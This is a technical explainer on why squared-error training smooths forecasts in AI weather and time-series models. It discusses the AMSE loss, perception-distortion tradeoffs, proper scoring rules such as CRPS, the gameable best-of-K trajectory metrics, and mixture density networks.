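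Garg and colleagues ran ten AI weather models for 15 days from 30 start dates and compared the forecasts' energy at each scale with that of ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with simulations. Seven of the models were trained with some form of squared error. After one day, the forecasts had close to the right energy down to wavelengths of about 270 km. By day 5, they had less than half the right energy at around 500 km, and by day 15 they had only half at about 1,300 km. Half the energy means 71% of the amplitude, so an optimal forecast would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the truth at that scale.

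The pattern was much the same in all seven of these models, despite their very different network designs. The three models with other training objectives kept their fine-scale energy, and one of them, Atlas, had too much of it. In *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (2026), an ocean model trained with squared error also had too little energy at the smallest scales in every field, from temperature to currents.

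Forecasts also get smoother further ahead because most of these models forecast in six-hour steps and use each output as the next input, so detail lost in one step is missing from the input to the next. If a model kept 95% of the amplitude of some fine pattern at each step and never rebuilt any of it, 36% would be left after five days and 13% after ten. Real models rebuild some detail from the larger patterns, so this is a worst case.

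Developers often train a model over several forecast steps in a row, which lowers the error of longer forecasts but makes them smoother. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) gave a model a short final phase of training on four-step forecasts instead of single steps. Its root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) fell, and so did its fine-scale energy. They describe the result as behaving like the mean of an ensemble.

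This makes RMSE a poor guide to how realistic a long forecast is. *Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2026) compares ten-day forecasts of geopotential at 500 hPa, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about 5 km up. For 2020, the model Baguan had the lowest RMSE, 628 m²/s², but it lost much of its variability after about day 5. The physics-based high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) scored 805, and predicting the seasonal normal scored 823. A single forecast drawn at random by GenCast, a model that produces ensembles, scored 843.

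So a detailed forecast from a strong model did worse than predicting the normal value. By the formula, this happens whenever the correlation is below 0.5. Baguan's squared error was about 56% of the GenCast draw's. A perfect average would have half the squared error of a perfect random draw, for the same reason that copying one driver's choice doubled the error in the car example.

### Changing the loss: the GraphCast experiment

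Subich and colleagues asked whether a model could give one sharp forecast without producing an ensemble. Their starting point was the squared error at a single scale. If a is the forecast's amplitude there, b the true amplitude and C the coherence, then the squared error is

(a - b)² + 2ab(1 - C)

The first term measures the wrong amplitude, and the second the wrong pattern. But the second term also contains a, so a model can reduce its penalty for a wrong pattern by making the pattern fainter. Their adjusted mean squared error, or AMSE, replaces ab with the larger of a² and b²:

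(a - b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 - C)

Shrinking the forecast no longer reduces the second term. This is the difference when the true amplitude is 1 and the coherence is 0.6:

| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | AMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 1.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

AMSE is lowest when the forecast has the true amplitude, whatever the coherence. It is still zero only for a perfect forecast, and it needs no extra settings, such as a cutoff between large and small scales.

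They applied it to the public version of GraphCast, which forecasts about 86 million numbers for each six-hour step on a quarter-degree grid (about 28 km at the equator). They continued training the finished model on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, starting with single six-hour steps and building up to 12 steps, or three days. This took about 26 GPU-days, while training a comparable model from scratch takes roughly a GPU-year. They tested the result on 2022 data, with the original GraphCast as the control.

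Subich and colleagues' main result is that retraining improved effective resolution, the smallest scale that a forecast represents realistically, from 1,250 km to 160 km. In five-day forecasts, the control had lost a quarter of its energy by wavenumber 32, a wavelength of 1,250 km. The retrained model smoothed intermediate scales slightly but did not show this steady loss. At long lead times, it instead had too much energy in the finest patterns, starting at around wavenumber 250, or 160 km, which they took as its limit.

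The 1,250 km and 160 km figures therefore reflect different errors, too little energy in one model and too much in the other. The size of the improvement also depends on the cutoff. Kasteleyn and colleagues place the limit where half the energy is gone, so their figures can't be compared with these. The two models' spectra differ greatly under any of these definitions, but "eight times sharper" would be too precise.

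The extra detail improves forecasts of tropical cyclone strength. Five days before Hurricane Ian's peak in September 2022, both models predicted the storm's position to within about 125 km, but the control made it much too weak. Over summer 2022, the control's storms were too weak by an amount that grew with lead time, while the retrained model's were about as strong as in the ECMWF data it learned from, which are themselves somewhat weak compared with observations. Position errors were equivalent because large-scale winds steer the storms and both models predict these winds well. Surface wind extremes also became more realistic. Temperature extremes at ground level hardly changed, because their fine pattern depends largely on local elevation, which the model always receives as input.

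A model could match the right energy by adding noise that has nothing to do with the weather. To check for this, Subich and colleagues built lagged ensembles, each combining nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart and predicted the same moment. The ensemble average had about the same RMSE as before, while the forecasts differed more from each other, which is an improvement because the original ensembles were under-dispersed. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rates the whole set of forecasts, also improved for most variables. But averaging nine forecasts smooths them again, so this test doesn't show most of the error that sharpness adds to a single forecast.

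Much of the improvement in CRPS came from the additional training. For geopotential at 500 hPa five days ahead, AMSE improved the score from 84.3 to 80.5. Control runs with the same extra training reached 82.1 with ordinary squared error and 80.6 with mean absolute error. For wind at 850 hPa, AMSE gave no improvement at five days. The extra training does not explain the sharper forecasts, because both control runs still smoothed the fine scales. Training with mean absolute error kept a little more detail at intermediate scales, but it predicts the median of many possible futures, which is also smooth.

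The version trained only on single steps generated the surplus energy at wavelengths as long as 450 km, and its long forecasts were less accurate at every scale. Rain was also an exception, with worse CRPS at short lead times and only small gains later. Rain falls in patches and is never negative, so a decomposition into waves suits it poorly.

### FastNet and later models

Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), from the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, tried the same loss on a different model in *FastNet*. They trained the model with squared error on a grid of about 1°, then continued with AMSE, adding weights that give fine scales more influence. The squared-error version lost energy at wavenumbers above about 10. The AMSE version kept its energy over a much wider range of wavenumbers, and its RMSE was only a few percent higher.

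Forecasting the fine scales at full amplitude adds little to the total error, because large patterns contain most of the atmosphere's energy and are much more predictable. The increase is much larger in the example above, which describes a single scale with a correlation of 0.6. There, going from amplitude 0.6 to 1 raises the squared error by 25% and the RMSE by 12%.

With AMSE instead of squared error, FastNet's forecasts of Hurricane Ian had better structure and more accurate peak winds from about five days ahead. Neither version reproduced the fall in pressure at the storm's centre, probably because the grid was too coarse. For the strongest winds of 2022, the squared-error version tended to predict too low a pressure with too weak a wind, which is physically inconsistent because deeper storms have stronger winds. The AMSE version more often predicted too high a pressure with too weak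 a wind, which is physically consistent.

Averaging also makes predicted winds too weak. Models usually predict wind as two components, east-west and north-south, and averaging these components over several possible directions lowers the speed. By the same formula as for waves, an uncertainty of 30 degrees in direction reduces the speed to about 87% of its true value, so a 20 m/s wind becomes 17.4 m/s even if there is no uncertainty about the speed. Dunstan and colleagues therefore calculated the loss on speed and direction separately, with extra weight on speed. The predicted speeds became more realistic, though the strongest winds were still too weak.

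Later work suggests that using AMSE only at the end of training can be enough to preserve fine-scale detail. Subramanian and colleagues trained a plain transformer with squared error and switched to AMSE for the last 5% of training. RMSE barely changed, and the spectra kept more fine-scale energy. For humidity about 3 km up, the spectrum of the 24-hour forecast closely matched ERA5.

Other losses that use a spectrum may still be minimized by the average. *MambaRain* (2026), a model that forecasts rain up to three hours ahead, tries to reduce blur from averaging with a loss that converts the predicted and true maps into waves and sums the squared differences between them. But by Parseval's theorem, this sum equals the ordinary squared error over the pixels up to a constant factor, so its minimum is still the conditional mean. AMSE avoids the average because it treats amplitude separately from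 pattern, and using waves is only a convenient way to separate the two.

### What a sharper forecast leaves out

A model trained with AMSE produces one future for each starting state, so its sharp map of a hurricane off Florida doesn't show whether the track is nearly certain or one of many possible tracks. A smoothed map at least gives a hint, because a storm that looks weak on it may have an uncertain track. Users of the sharp map have to get that information elsewhere, for example from an ensemble.

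The single future that the model predicts may also be one that could not happen. In the earlier example, a storm is equally likely to hit either of two places. For patterns much smaller than the distance between the places, a forecast of one storm has a coherence of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so 0.5 on average. A forecast of both storms at 71% strength has the correct total energy and a coherence of 0.71 whichever place is hit. Its expected AMSE is therefore lower, 0.59 against 1. So the loss restores the strength of the averaged pattern without choosing between the two places. This matters much less for a single hurricane whose position is uncertain by about 100 km, which may be why the GraphCast results on cyclones look so good.

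A forecast with realistic energy can still be physically wrong. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* (2026) argues that because the equations of fluid motion are nonlinear, the average of several solutions is usually not a solution itself. For example, if the wind will blow at 10 m/s from either the east or the west, each outcome has 50 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram of air, but the average wind is zero and has none. AMSE corrects the total energy at each scale, but it doesn't check the relation between wind, pressure and temperature at each place.

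A general theorem from image restoration shows that any single forecast must give up some accuracy to be realistic. Models that produce ensembles can provide both, because their sharp forecasts can be averaged when a user wants low error. One difficulty with these models is that training with CRPS alone leaves too much energy at small scales. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) lists three remedies that developers have used.

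### Other causes of smoothness

Neural networks tend to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, so if training stops early, fine patterns may be faint because the network has not learned them yet. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* lists this preference for low frequencies among the usual explanations for missing detail, along with the rarity of extreme events in the training data.

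The design of the network can also blur a forecast. Weather systems move long distances, and a network that mixes only neighbouring grid points has to move a feature in many small steps, each of which can spread it out. Pereira and colleagues tested this by training networks to move a smooth blob across the globe. Standard networks with about 45,000 parameters worked over short distances but failed when the blob had to travel further than they could pass information. A layer with only 20 parameters, designed to look up where the air at each point came from, kept the blob's shape and got worse only gradually with distance.

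They then built a full weather model, PARADIS, around such layers. At long lead times it kept more fine-scale energy than GraphCast or Aurora, and this extra energy also matched the real weather better. Aurora still had the lower ten-day RMSE for geopotential in 2022, at 673 against 754 for PARADIS. The models also differ in their training and losses, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra detail comes from the design.

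Some artefacts do come from the model's design. Both versions of FastNet had too much energy near wavenumber 100, which matches the 2° spacing of the network's internal mesh. Changing the loss to AMSE did not remove the excess, but adding the slopes between neighbouring grid points to the loss largely did. Physics-based models lose detail too, because their numerical methods damp the smallest scales to keep the simulation stable.

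Comparing amplitude with coherence helps separate these causes. If a forecast's amplitude at some scale is well below its coherence, the model is smoothing more than minimizing squared error requires, and the network or the numerical method is a likely reason. If the two are equal, the loss explains the amplitude, as it seems to for GraphCast. Even then, the comparison doesn't show whether the atmosphere is unpredictable at that scale or the network has failed to learn something predictable.

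## When is an averaged forecast useful, and how should forecasts be scored?

An averaged forecast can be right for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose a town's electricity demand is equally likely to peak at 18:00 or 20:00, and is 100 MW at the peak and 40 MW at the other hour. A model trained with squared error predicts 70 MW for both hours.

The town uses 140 MWh over those two hours whichever hour the peak falls in, and the forecast also adds up to 140 MWh. That is good enough for a supplier who only has to buy the right total amount of energy. But a grid operator who kept 70 MW of power stations ready would be 30 MW short in the peak hour every evening.

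The averaged forecast gives the correct total because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But its peak is 70 MW, while the real peak is always 100 MW. The same problem affects any quantity that does not rise in proportion to demand. Heat losses in a cable, for example, grow roughly with the square of the current, so the averaged forecast would underestimate them by about 16%. Averaging winds causes the same kind of error in kinetic energy.

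### Matching the forecast to the cost

Suppose each MW of idle capacity at 18:00 costs the operator 1 unit and each missing MW costs 9. Preparing 70 MW costs 150 units on average, because the operator has 30 MW too much half the time and 30 MW too little the other half. Preparing 100 MW costs 30 units on average.

The mean is the best forecast when the loss is squared error or another Bregman loss. When surplus and shortage each have a fixed price per MW, the best forecast is a quantile. If surplus costs 1 per MW and shortage costs 9, it is the 90% quantile, which is 100 MW. If the decision links the two hours, for example because a power station takes three hours to start, the operator needs the probability of each possible evening as a whole rather than a separate number for each hour.

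In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting advises anyone who asks for a single number to either announce the score in advance or name the summary they want, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and then use a score that is consistent for it. The paper simulates a volatile asset over 100,000 days to show what can happen otherwise. One forecaster knows the process and predicts the true conditional mean every day. A "pessimist" always predicts 0.05 and an "optimist" always predicts 5, although the long-run average is 1.

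The informed forecaster wins on squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist wins on absolute error, by 0.96 to 0.97. The daily values are so skewed that about 68% of them fall below the conditional mean, so a very low guess does well. The optimist wins when the error is divided by the forecast, because a large forecast makes the ratio small. Dividing the error by the outcome gives the percentage error, which favours forecasts close to zero. In three business surveys from 1995 to 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used the percentage error.

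### Why the most accurate forecasts vary too little

A user who wants the mean may also want forecasts that vary as much as reality does, for example to simulate a year of demand. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) prove in *Expectations vs. Realities* that a deterministic forecast cannot be both the mean and realistic if the input leaves any uncertainty about the outcome. They call forecasts realistic if the forecasts, collected over many occasions, have the same distribution as the outcomes.

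The proof uses the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

The left side is the variance of the outcomes over all occasions. The first term on the right is the variance of the conditional mean as the input changes, and the second is the average variance that remains once the input is known. Green and colleagues use the term "conditional uncertainty gap" for the second term divided by the total variance.

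Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 30 MW, so its variance is 900, and the weather explains 576 of that. The remaining 324, or 36% of the variance, is unexplained. The forecast with the lowest MSE is the conditional mean given the weather, which has a variance of 576 and a standard deviation of only 24 MW, so its distribution differs from that of the outcomes. Any forecast with the right distribution has a variance of 900, so it can't be the conditional mean, and its MSE must be higher. Adding randomness to the conditional mean doesn't avoid this, because it raises the expected squared error.

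This is the same damping seen in weather forecasts. The forecast's standard deviation is 24/30 = 0.8 of the true one, and its correlation with the outcome is also 0.8.

Baattrup and colleagues use the same law to argue that reconstructed measurements are too narrowly distributed, and they extend the claim to models trained with absolute error, for which it is not true in general. Suppose that for half of all inputs the outcome is +1 with probability 51% and otherwise 0, and for the other half it is -1 with probability 51% and otherwise 0. The best forecasts under absolute error are the medians, +1 and -1, which have a variance of 1, while the outcomes have a variance of 0.51.

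### The same conflict in image restoration

Restoring an image means recovering the original from a blurred, noisy or low-resolution copy, and many originals can fit the same copy. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) distinguishes a restoration method's distortion from its perceptual quality. Distortion is the average difference between the restored images and the originals. Perceptual quality is how closely the restored images as a group follow the distribution of natural images, which determines how often an ideal observer could tell them from real ones.

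"The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" (Blau and Michaeli, 2018) proves that lowering the permitted distortion can never improve the best perceptual quality a method can reach. The curve relating the two is also convex, so near the lowest possible distortion a tiny gain in accuracy comes with a large loss of realism. The proof holds however distortion is measured, so a measure closer to human vision can soften the conflict but not remove it.

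Choosing the most probable answer instead of the average does not help either. In a version of their example, a value is -1, 0 or +1 with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and the camera adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the possible values for a given reading can lie anywhere between -1 and +1, although the true value is always one of three numbers. The most probable value for any reading is always -1 or +1, so 0 never appears in the restored data even though a fifth of the true values are 0.

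Drawing a forecast at random from p(y|x) gives it the right distribution and only doubles the lowest possible MSE, so realism never requires a larger increase. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms that enlarge images fourfold, and none had both the lowest error and the best perceptual quality. The most realistic algorithms had nearly √2 times the RMSE of the most accurate ones, which corresponds to nearly twice the MSE.

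Twice the MSE is often more than necessary. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the exact curve for squared error:

D(P) = D* + (P* - P)²

Here P is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the forecasts and that of the outcomes, meaning the root-mean-square distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. D* is the MSE of the conditional mean, and P* is the value of P when the forecast is the conditional mean. The formula applies for P up to P*.

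For the weather forecast with a correlation of 0.6, and assuming bell curves, D* is 0.64 and P* is 1 - 0.6 = 0.4. A perfectly realistic forecast therefore has a mean squared error of at least 0.64 + 0.4² = 0.80, the same as the full-amplitude forecast in the earlier calculation. A random draw has an error of 1.28, which is twice D*. For a single image in the car example, a random choice between left and right is the only way to match the distribution, so perfect realism does double the error.

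The extra error is the square of the distance moved, so small moves away from the average add little error. In the same weather example, letting the MSE rise by 5%, from 0.64 to 0.672, is enough to close 45% of the distance to the true distribution.

### How much realism a small loss of accuracy buys

Green and colleagues measured this with trained models, beginning with the Mackey-Glass system, a delayed-feedback equation from a 1977 paper on physiological control. They added random noise so that the same past could lead to different futures, and simulated 1,000 continuations from each starting point to measure the gap directly. In one setting, the gap was 0.05 at 20 steps ahead, 0.57 at 100 and 0.87 at 200.

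They scored each model on MSE and on a simpler Wasserstein distance, computed by sorting the forecasts and the outcomes separately, pairing them by rank and averaging the differences. At 20 steps ahead, the models with low MSE also had a low distance. At 200 steps, the models fell along a curve, from accurate but too uniform forecasts to more varied but less accurate ones. A forecaster with access to the true distribution faced the same choice, since predicting the distribution's mean gave a lower MSE and predicting a single random draw from it gave a more realistic spread.

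They then used nine public data sets, covering electricity, traffic, weather, air quality and exchange rates. With seven series from each and 200 steps ahead, this gave 12,600 comparisons. In each one, they looked for a model whose MSE was at most 5% above the lowest but whose forecasts were more realistic. The median gain in realism was 17.3%, and the gain was larger than the percentage loss in MSE in 30.6% of cases. (Both figures are medians over the data sets.)

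These two numbers are hard to reconcile if they describe the same cases. No eligible model could lose more than 5% in MSE, so a median gain of 17.3% over all cases would mean success in at least half of them. The 17.3% gain probably covers only the minority of cases where a suitable alternative existed. The result was stronger with a broader set of models that included recent neural networks, where realism improved by more than 5% in 67% to 94% of cases in five tests.

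The Wasserstein distance also ignores the order of the values in time. On four other measures, most of which take order or shape into account, the median gains were 7% to 11% and the success rates were 4% to 19%.

Some forecasting methods consistently fell at one end of the curve. A direct model outputs all 200 steps at once, while a recursive model predicts one step and uses that prediction as input for the next. Green and colleagues also trained normalizing flows, networks that turn random noise into possible outcomes, and used either one draw or the average of several as the forecast. The table shows the share of comparisons that each method won, averaged over the nine data sets and the simulated system.

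| Method | Lowest MSE | Most realistic spread |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, single prediction | 60% | 6% |
| Recursive, single prediction | 19% | 39% |
| Direct flow, average of draws | 19% | 2% |
| Direct flow, one draw | 0% | 49% |
| Recursive flow, average of draws | 1% | 0% |
| Recursive flow, one draw | 0% | 3% |

The averages don't show how much the results differed between datasets. Recursive single predictions won 92% of the realism comparisons on the weather data, while single draws from a direct flow won 86% on one of the traffic sets.

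Green and colleagues propose a way to select models that still uses MSE. It finds the model with the lowest MSE on validation data, keeps every model within a chosen tolerance of it, and picks the one with the most realistic spread. The tolerance should be near zero if small errors have serious consequences, and can be wider for simulation or stress testing.

Forecasts can match the overall spread of outcomes without suiting their inputs. Suppose a television schedule reveals whether the peak in the power example comes at 18:00 or 20:00. A forecaster who reads the schedule but always names the wrong hour still predicts 40 MW and 100 MW equally often at each hour, so the distribution matches perfectly. The squared error is 60² = 3,600 for each hour, compared with 900 for the uninformed average, which is why MSE comes first in the rule.

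### Scores for a whole distribution

A forecaster who reports a distribution does not have to choose between accuracy and realism in advance, because users can take its mean, a quantile or random draws from it. But the distribution then needs its own score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the distribution they believe. It is strictly proper if reporting any other distribution gives a worse expected result.

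Suppose 70% of drivers pass on the right, and a forecaster states a probability p that a driver will do so. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and the result (1 or 0), reporting the true 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. With squared differences, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The squared version, the Brier score from 1950, is strictly proper, meaning that reporting the true probability gives a lower expected penalty than reporting any other value.

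For a continuous outcome, a common choice is the negative log-likelihood, -log p(y), where p(y) is the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. It is strictly proper, and it heavily penalizes forecasts that treat the actual outcome as nearly impossible. *Lossless Compression* (Wan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that always lands at one of two points. A narrow bell curve halfway between them has the lowest possible MSE, yet its negative log-likelihood grows without limit as the curve narrows. A better likelihood also lets a program compress the data into fewer bits. The score requires a density, so it cannot be used on a point prediction.

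The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can score both. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the formula

CRPS = E|X - y| - ½ E|X - X′|

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, which offsets part of the distance that an uncertain forecast inevitably has. (An equivalent formula integrates the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome.) For a point prediction, both draws are the same and the score becomes the absolute error.

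In a simplified version of the car example, drivers pass at exactly -1 or +1, with equal probability. If the forecast is this true distribution and the outcome is +1, a draw is 0 or 2 away from the outcome, so the first term is 1. Two draws also differ by 0 or 2, and half of their average difference is 0.5, so the CRPS is 1 - 0.5 = 0.5. A point prediction a anywhere from -1 to +1 has an error of either 1 - a or 1 + a, which averages to 1. The true distribution therefore scores better than any single position, including either of the peaks.

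Several forecasts compare as follows when the peaks have their original width of 0.1. Lower is better for both scores. Negative log-likelihood can be below zero because a density can exceed 1.

| Forecast | Negative log-likelihood | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | -0.19 | 0.53 |
| One wide bell curve, with the true mean and standard deviation | 1.42 | 0.60 |
| Both peaks, but 90% of the probability on the right | 0.32 | 0.83 |
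| One narrow bell curve at 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 49.1 | 0.94 |
| Point prediction at 0 | cannot be scored | 1.00 |

Both scores rank the same forecast best but differ on the second best. Negative log-likelihood ranks the forecast with both peaks and the wrong split second, while CRPS ranks the single wide bell curve second, which places 38% of cars close to the obstacle. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to fit the use. CRPS only mildly penalizes probability placed in an empty gap between peaks, so a model can have a fairly good CRPS without representing the peaks.

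CRPS is easy to estimate by replacing its expectations with averages over N samples. Dividing the sum of absolute differences between samples by N(N - 1) instead of N² removes a small bias.

The energy score extends CRPS to several numbers at once by replacing the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. In the power example, the possible evenings are (100, 40) and (40, 100), which are 84.9 MW apart. The true distribution scores 21.2 and the average (70, 70) scores 42.4. A third forecast gives each hour a 50% chance of 100 MW but treats the hours as independent, so it allows evenings with two peaks or none. Its CRPS is 15 for each hour, the same as the true distribution's. Its energy score is 25.6, which is worse than the true distribution's 21.2, but not by much.

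The variogram score uses the differences between pairs of values. The two hours always differ by 60 MW, but their average difference under the independent forecast is 30 MW, so that forecast's penalty is (60 - 30)² = 900, while the true distribution's is 0. But adding 1,000 MW to every value in the true forecast would leave the score at 0. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so forecasters have to use it with another score.

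A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of outcomes fall inside its 90% prediction intervals. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because a forecaster that gives the same long-run distribution every day is also calibrated. Among calibrated forecasts, the sharper ones, with narrower intervals, are more useful. A forecaster can also be calibrated overall even if its intervals are too wide for some kinds of input and too narrow for others.

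### Best-of-K error and how to game it

Researchers who predict the paths of pedestrians, cars and aircraft often score forecasts without using probabilities. The model makes K guesses, and only the one closest to the real path counts. *FlowATC* (2026), a paper on aircraft, defines the usual versions of this score, minADE and minFDE. For minADE, each guess's distance from the real path is averaged over all time steps, and the score is the lowest of the K averages. For minFDE, it is the lowest of the K distances at the last time step.

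The motive is reasonable, since a recording contains only one of the paths that an aircraft could have taken, but the score is not proper. In the car example, a forecaster who makes two random draws from the true distribution has an average best-of-2 error of about 0.56, because both draws land on the wrong side a quarter of the time. Guessing -1 and +1 every time gives an error of 0.08. That error would be the same if 99% of drivers passed on the right, so the score does not reflect how likely each side is.

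With more guesses, a forecaster can spread them over the whole area. *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2022) tests this with a hand-made predictor that takes a pedestrian's last velocity and outputs 20 evenly spread paths. It matched or beat leading models on best-of-20 error, but its paths collided with those of other pedestrians too often for it to be a good predictor. *Vision-based Multi-future Trajectory Prediction* (2023) attributes this to an information leak, since the real path determines which guess is scored and the bad guesses add nothing to the error.

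The choice of K also affects comparisons. *EgoDex* (2025) notes in its tests on human hand movements that a deterministic model has the same error for every K, while a model that samples improves as K increases. A sampling model's lead at K = 20 may therefore come partly from having 20 attempts. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained for the score, by outputting exactly six paths and learning only from the closest one, tend to produce tightly clustered predictions. As a result, they do badly on scores that check whether a prediction lands inside a set window around the real path.

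### Two tests in which the ranking changes

Baattrup and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters by training models to recover z from a noisy reading of z². They drew z evenly from -5 to 5, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and trained each model on 50,000 examples. The squared-error model learned to predict 0 for every reading, because z and -z were equally likely. The other networks output one bell curve, two bell curves or, for a normalizing flow, a distribution of any shape.

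The comparison used RMSE, CRPS and a measure of the overall spread on 10,000 new examples. The spread measure takes one prediction per example, sorts the predictions into 50 bins and compares the counts with those of the true values. If the predictions and true values had the same distribution, chance alone would produce a score near 49.

| Model | RMSE | CRPS | Mismatch in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
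| Squared error | 2.88 | 2.49 | 434,000 |
| One bell curve | 4.05 | 1.51 | 5,400 |
| Two bell curves | 4.06 | 1.29 | 61 |
| Flow, one draw | 4.09 | 1.29 | 53 |
| Flow, average of 500 draws | 2.88 | 2.49 | 182,000 |

The squared-error model has the best RMSE but is nearly the worst on every other measure. The model with one bell curve does much better on CRPS, but its 90% prediction sets cover more than half of the range from -5 to 5. The prediction sets of the flow and the two-curve network are a few times narrower and split into two separate intervals.

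In the last row, averaging the flow's draws brings its RMSE down to that of the squared-error model, so the flow can provide everything that model provides and the distribution as well. Its RMSE of 4.09 was poor because it was computed from a single random draw, whereas the mean minimizes expected squared error. The ratio of 4.09 to 2.88 is about √2, as theory predicts. RMSE is a fair score for the mean, but not for choosing between models that report different things.

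A harder test used about 950,000 simulated particle collisions that each produced a pair of top quarks. Two neutrinos escape the detector, so the same measurements can fit more than one motion of the quarks. For one angle with a two-peaked distribution, a transformer trained with squared error had a lower RMSE than the flow (1.51 against 1.78) but a worse CRPS (0.94 against 0.55). The mismatch in spread was 14,901 for the transformer and 262 for the flow, where about 99 would be ideal. Adding a training penalty that pushes the transformer's predictions of two other quantities towards the right overall spread reduced its mismatch only to 11,015.

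They also report that a second flow, trained by a different method, had a similar CRPS but gave intervals that contained the truth too rarely. This result is harder to interpret because their calibration check uses conformal prediction, which adjusts the intervals on held-out examples and guarantees the stated coverage for any model. Each result in the collision test comes from a single training run, but the gaps between the flows and the transformers are much larger than the variation they saw between versions of the flow.

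The collision test included an older method that solves the equations of the decay algebraically and picks one solution. Its mismatch in spread was 462, far closer to the flow's than to the transformers'. But its CRPS was 1.04, the worst of the five methods, because it often picked the wrong solution for an individual collision.

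## How do mixture outputs represent several peaks, and how do they fail?

A model can report a distribution with several peaks only if its output can describe one. Bishop's mixture density network (1994) outputs the numbers that define K bell curves, called components. Component k has a weight α_k, a centre μ_k and a width σ_k, and the predicted distribution is the weighted sum of the curves:

p(y|x) = Σ α_k N(y; μ_k, σ_k²)

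The network calculates all these numbers from x, so it can predict two peaks for one camera image and one peak for the next. The car example is such a sum, with K = 2.

The last layer of a network produces numbers of any sign and size, but the weights have to be positive and add up to 1, and the widths have to be positive. The weights usually go through a softmax, which divides the exponential of each raw number by the sum of all the exponentials, so raw numbers of 0 and 0.85 become weights of 30% and 70%. The centres need no adjustment. Bishop passed the raw widths through an exponential too. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, prefer the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), plus a small constant, because the exponential's steep slope can make training unstable.

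Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the recorded outcomes, a strictly proper score:

L = -log Σ α_k N(y; μ_k, σ_k²)

An outcome twenty standard deviations from the center of every curve has a density below 10⁻⁸⁶. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so programs work with the logarithms of the terms instead.

### How the components share out the outcomes

The derivative of the logarithm of a sum is the derivative of the sum divided by the sum. The derivative of a bell curve with respect to its centre is the curve itself times (y - μ_k)/σ_k². Together, these two rules give

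∂L/∂μ_k = -ρ_k (y - μ_k)/σ_k²

where

ρ_k = α_k N(y; μ_k, σ_k²) / Σ_j α_j N(y; μ_j, σ_j²)

The fraction ρ_k, called the component's responsibility for the outcome, is the probability under the current model that the outcome came from component k. The responsibilities for one outcome add up to 1. The rest of the formula is the pull toward the outcome that squared error produces, scaled by 1/σ_k². So each component has its own squared-error loss, weighted by its responsibility.

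Suppose a network for the car starts with centres at -0.5 and +0.5, widths of 0.5 and equal weights, and the next recorded pass is at +0.96. The right-hand component has 98% of the responsibility for this outcome, so the pull on its centre is 1.80, compared with 0.12 on the left-hand centre. The example therefore mainly moves the centre that was already close. Plain squared error would pull harder on the left-hand centre, because it is 1.46 away and the right-hand one is only 0.46 away. By the time the centres reach -1 and +1 with widths of 0.1, the left-hand component's responsibility for this outcome is below 10⁻⁸³, and drivers on the right no longer affect it.

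The gradients for the weights and widths also depend on the responsibility ρ_k. The derivative of L with respect to the raw output for a weight is α_k - ρ_k, so training raises a component's weight when its responsibility for an outcome exceeds that weight. The derivative with respect to the width is ρ_k(1/σ_k - (y - μ_k)²/σ_k³), so training widens a component when the outcome is more than σ_k from its mean and narrows it when the outcome is closer.

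For a group of similar inputs, these pulls balance when each centre is the responsibility-weighted average of the outcomes and each weight is the component's average responsibility. A mixture network therefore still averages, but each component averages only the outcomes it is responsible for. If 70% of drivers pass on the right, the weights settle at 0.3 and 0.7 while the centres stay at -1 and +1. A user can still calculate the conditional mean as Σ α_k μ_k, and also the probability that a car comes within 0.5 of the obstacle, which can't be calculated from the mean alone.

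### Ways in which training goes wrong

If two components start with the same weight, centre and width, they have the same responsibility for every outcome and receive identical gradients, so they never separate. Random starting parameters make the components differ, but nearly identical components can take a very long time to separate.

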